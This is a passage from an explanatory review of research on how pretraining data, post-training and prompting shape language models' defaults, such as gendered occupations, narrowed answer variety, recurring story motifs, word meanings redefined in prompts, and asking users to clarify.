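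Synthetic documents are hard to scale to many subjects. At half a billion tokens each, a hundred subjects would fill an entire midtraining stage like theirs. Shifting the meaning of one noun may take far less text than shifting the character of AI, but none of these studies tested an everyday word like "bat". Changing the source mix affects thousands of words at once, including ones no developer has thought to check.

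Targeted documents therefore suit a short list of defaults that a developer has already measured and considers important. They also make it easier to tell what caused a change. Kumar and colleagues could vary a single motive and keep the rest of the text the same, whereas replacing text from shops with text from newspapers changes topics, style and vocabulary together.

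## Whether post-training and prompting change the defaults

Almost everyone uses models that developers have already turned into assistants, and users then add their own instructions. Balancing the crawl achieves little if either step can easily replace a default, but the crawl matters more if post-training preserves or strengthens the default. Nayeem and Rafiei measured a stronger preference for American spelling after post-training, whereas post-training shrank the gap that Tice and colleagues had created with their documents about AI.

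### Gender and occupation

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced associations between gender and occupation from the Dolma corpus to the finished assistant trained on it, OLMo-7B. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted words like "she" and "him" in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

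They then had three versions of the model write over 3 million texts about people in these occupations. One had only been through pretraining. Another had also learned from example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The last, OLMo Instruct, had gone through a further step, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each of many pairs. The researchers kept the texts whose gendered words all indicated the same gender. The table shows how many percentage points women's share rose or fell compared with Dolma:

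| Occupations | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −9 | +11 | +27 |
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Computing and mathematics | −6 | +18 | +47 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

Across occupations, women's share in the pretrained model's texts correlated strongly with their share in the Dolma corpus, but the model exaggerated men's lead. The average distance from an even split was 25 percentage points in Dolma and 35 in the model's texts. After fine-tuning, the correlation was only low to moderate. The fine-tuned model, Instruct, was on average as far from an even split as Dolma, but it overrepresented women in most occupations.

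The post-training data leaned male too, so the model wasn't just copying it. In the fine-tuning data, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the DPO data, both the preferred and the rejected answers leaned male, but the rejected ones leaned further. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two, so it could still push the model toward women.

Part of the change may come from the prompts. The pretrained model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the other two answered requests to describe a specific person.

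In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested one model from a newer family, OLMo 3, after pretraining and after each of three post-training stages: fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. They prompted the model to write a story about someone in one of 15 occupations and to fill in missing details such as name and gender. Another model labeled the main character's gender in each of 9,600 stories. Its labels were right 90.5% of the time on stories where the prompt had stated the gender.

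Even before post-training, OLMo 3 made characters female more often than US labor figures would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied. Post-training widened the gap, except in the most male-dominated occupations. After fine-tuning, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those for the pretrained model, rising to 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the pretrained model made characters in an occupation female half the time, the increase after reinforcement learning would bring that to 76%. The margins of error for the three stages overlap heavily, so the evidence that post-training as a whole raised the odds is much stronger than the evidence that every stage did.

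The fine-tuning data again doesn't explain the change. It contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, but its mentions of these occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues didn't count gender in the pretraining corpus or the preference data.

In both studies, post-training moved the default toward women. Their results for the pretrained models seem to conflict, but Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo with its corpus, while Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with the workforce. The models also learned from different corpora, and a prompt that asks for a name and gender may produce a different default from one that leaves gender to the model's choice of pronoun. Stories in particular may favor women, since 79% of the protagonists in the stories Che and colleagues generated with Qwen2.5-7B were female.

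Both results conflict with the claim that the corpus determines the default. The corpus seems to influence which occupations lean male or female more than it influences the final percentages. In OLMo 3, the odds of a female character were still over a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter.

This makes it harder for a developer to reach a chosen default by rebalancing the sources. Suppose a pretrained model portrays 20% of engineers as women, and a new source mix raises that to 30%. If post-training multiplies the odds by 3.14 in both cases, the finished models will portray 44% and 57% of engineers as women. The new mix still has an effect, but a developer who wanted 30% would overshoot either way. A single multiplier is also too simple, because Thaler and colleagues found much larger changes in science than in construction. The developer would have to measure the default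 in the finished assistant and work backward to the source mix.

### Why post-training might narrow the answers

Post-training can also make a model's most likely answer even more likely. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this effect to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, using a pretrained model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

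The theory treats the rating of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as its true usefulness plus a bonus for being typical:

reward(*x*, *y*) = usefulness(*x*, *y*) + α log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p* is the pretrained model's probability. Training maximizes the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. Among equally useful answers, the best solution gives each one a probability proportional to

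*p*(*y* | *x*)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If γ is 5, a 60/40 split between two meanings becomes 88/12. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model. But these estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so they don't give a value for γ.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) identifies the penalty as the cause, because it can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. The standard method converts a 60/40 split among raters into a reward difference of log 1.5, and training divides that difference by β, the penalty's weight. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model picks the majority's choice over the other about 98% of the time.

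These explanations imply different roles for the crawl. If raters reward typical text, post-training strengthens whatever default the crawl produced, and a small change in the source mix could decide which meaning becomes the default. If most raters prefer one meaning for its own sake, it can become the default even if it was less common in the crawl.

### How much the answers narrow

Post-training can severely narrow the range of a model's answers. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that for one 70-billion-parameter model, a measure of how much answers differ in meaning fell from 22.5% before post-training to 5.3% after DPO. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 answered "California" 95 of the 100 times it was asked to name a US state.

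Preference training isn't always the main cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, for *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the pretrained model's:

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left (%) |
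|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, where its examples came from only two other models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, used examples from a wider range of models, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Broader post-training data may therefore undo some of the narrowing without any change to the crawl.

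Post-training can make answers better but less varied. Sixteen stories from the pretrained model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 after post-training. But an automatic judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

Post-training doesn't always narrow a model's output, either. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stories about workers mostly became more varied in content after post-training, perhaps partly because the pretrained model's stories were more repetitive to begin with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can end up with too much variety or too little, depending on the model and the dataset.

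### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Some defaults of finished assistants are rare in the crawl. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models from different developers prompts such as "Write a story". About 51% of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. 88% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian".

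The word "lighthouse" occurred 3,005 times per million words in these stories, compared with 5.5 in published novels and 4.6 in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data. No realistic mixture of novels and web fiction would therefore make lighthouses a common setting. Even the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data used the word only 10.1 times per million.

Only 3,053 of those 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose, however, from 3% in the fine-tuning data to 8% in the DPO data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid such material, which would leave stories about lighthouse keepers as the safe choice.

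They didn't test that or give the same prompts to a pretrained model. A lighthouse could be more likely to follow "Write a story" than its overall frequency suggests, because few novels begin with that request. But the gap is several hundredfold, which is evidence against the idea that post-training only sharpens the most common patterns in the crawl.

### Getting the variety back with a prompt

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompt that asks for several answers and their probabilities. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 named 20 different states, and California only 5 times in 100. Most of the gain in variety comes from asking for a list. On questions with many correct answers, models gave 10% of the possible answers when asked for one at a time, 64% when asked for lists, and 67% when asked for lists with probabilities.

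Claude Sonnet 4's answers match the corpus most closely when the model states probabilities. The researchers counted how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public web corpus, and compared those shares with the model's answers. The mismatch, measured as KL divergence (0 is a perfect match), was 0.76 for single answers, 0.44 for a list and 0.15 for the stated probabilities. The model may therefore retain the proportions it learned in pretraining even though its usual answers have narrowed. The stated probabilities may instead reflect general knowledge about which states people mention most, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for the model's undisclosed training data.

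Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of variety on their own, but they tested this by switching off a model's written reasoning, which is a much weaker test than asking for several answers.

### Giving a word a new meaning

A prompt can also redefine a word. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) measured how often a new definition overrides the meaning a model already knows. They gave new meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns and had nine models translate sentences containing them into English. One prompt redefined the word for "programmer" as "apple".

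The models used the new meaning in 75% of translations and the familiar one in 19%. Most of the rest contained neither. The models used the new meaning 86% of the time when the sentence suited it, as a sentence about ripeness suits "apple", and still used it 64% of the time when the sentence suited the familiar meaning. In a second experiment, both meanings came from the same category, such as two fruits, and fitted the sentence equally well. The models used the new meaning 80% of the time.

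The models adopted the new meaning slightly less often for common words (71%) than for rare ones (79%). Among the animal names, the common words are more than ten times as frequent as the rare ones, so a large difference in exposure had only a modest effect. However, the frequencies come from a general Chinese corpus and may not match those in the models' training data.

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect:

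| How the prompt presented the new meaning | Translations that used it (%) |
|---|---|
| With an instruction to ignore new rules | 60 |
| As a rule in a language game | 72 |
| As usage in a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78 |
| As a plain dictionary entry | 82 |
| With an instruction to follow it | 84 |

A learned meaning is therefore so easy to override that most models used the new meaning even when the prompt told them to ignore it. When GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering, its rate of using the new meaning despite that instruction fell from 29% to zero. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen models, which used the new meaning almost every time.

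If a sports shop tells its chatbot that "bat" means a baseball bat, the chatbot may give the wrong answer to a customer who mentions a bat in the attic. Softer wording should help. When Wu and colleagues replaced "means" with "may mean", adoption of the new meaning fell from 64% to 39% in sentences that suited the familiar meaning, but only from 86% to 75% in sentences that suited the new one.

These tests required models to accept false definitions, and the researchers avoided words with several strong meanings, so choosing between two real meanings of "bat" should be easier. A default that involves many small choices is harder to override. When asked for British English, the larger models still kept many American forms. Stating a meaning also works only if the user thinks to do it, and people who type "bat" may not notice that the word is ambiguous.

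### Asking the user

A model could instead reply with a question about which kind of bat the user means. This needs no judgment about the right default, but the user has to send an extra message. If 60% of users mean the animal, always describing the animal gives the other 40% a wrong answer. The question is then worthwhile if the extra message is less than 40% as annoying as a wrong answer. If 95% mean the animal, the threshold drops to 5%, so a good default is still better for most words.

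Ellinger and colleagues' results suggest that models often leave out a word's other meanings. At most 16% of the explanations for a five-year-old covered or hinted at them, and the share that asked the user for clarification could be much lower.

Post-training may make this worse. A model that generates clarifying questions only when it is uncertain needs probabilities that reflect how divided its users are. If post-training has sharpened a 60/40 split into 95/5, the model will appear confident and rarely generate them. The training data must also contain enough examples of the less common meaning for the model to learn it.

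Asking the user questions is less practical for other kinds of default. Few people who want a short story about a nurse would welcome questions about the nurse's age, sex and nationality, and when a program runs unattended, there may be nobody to answer.
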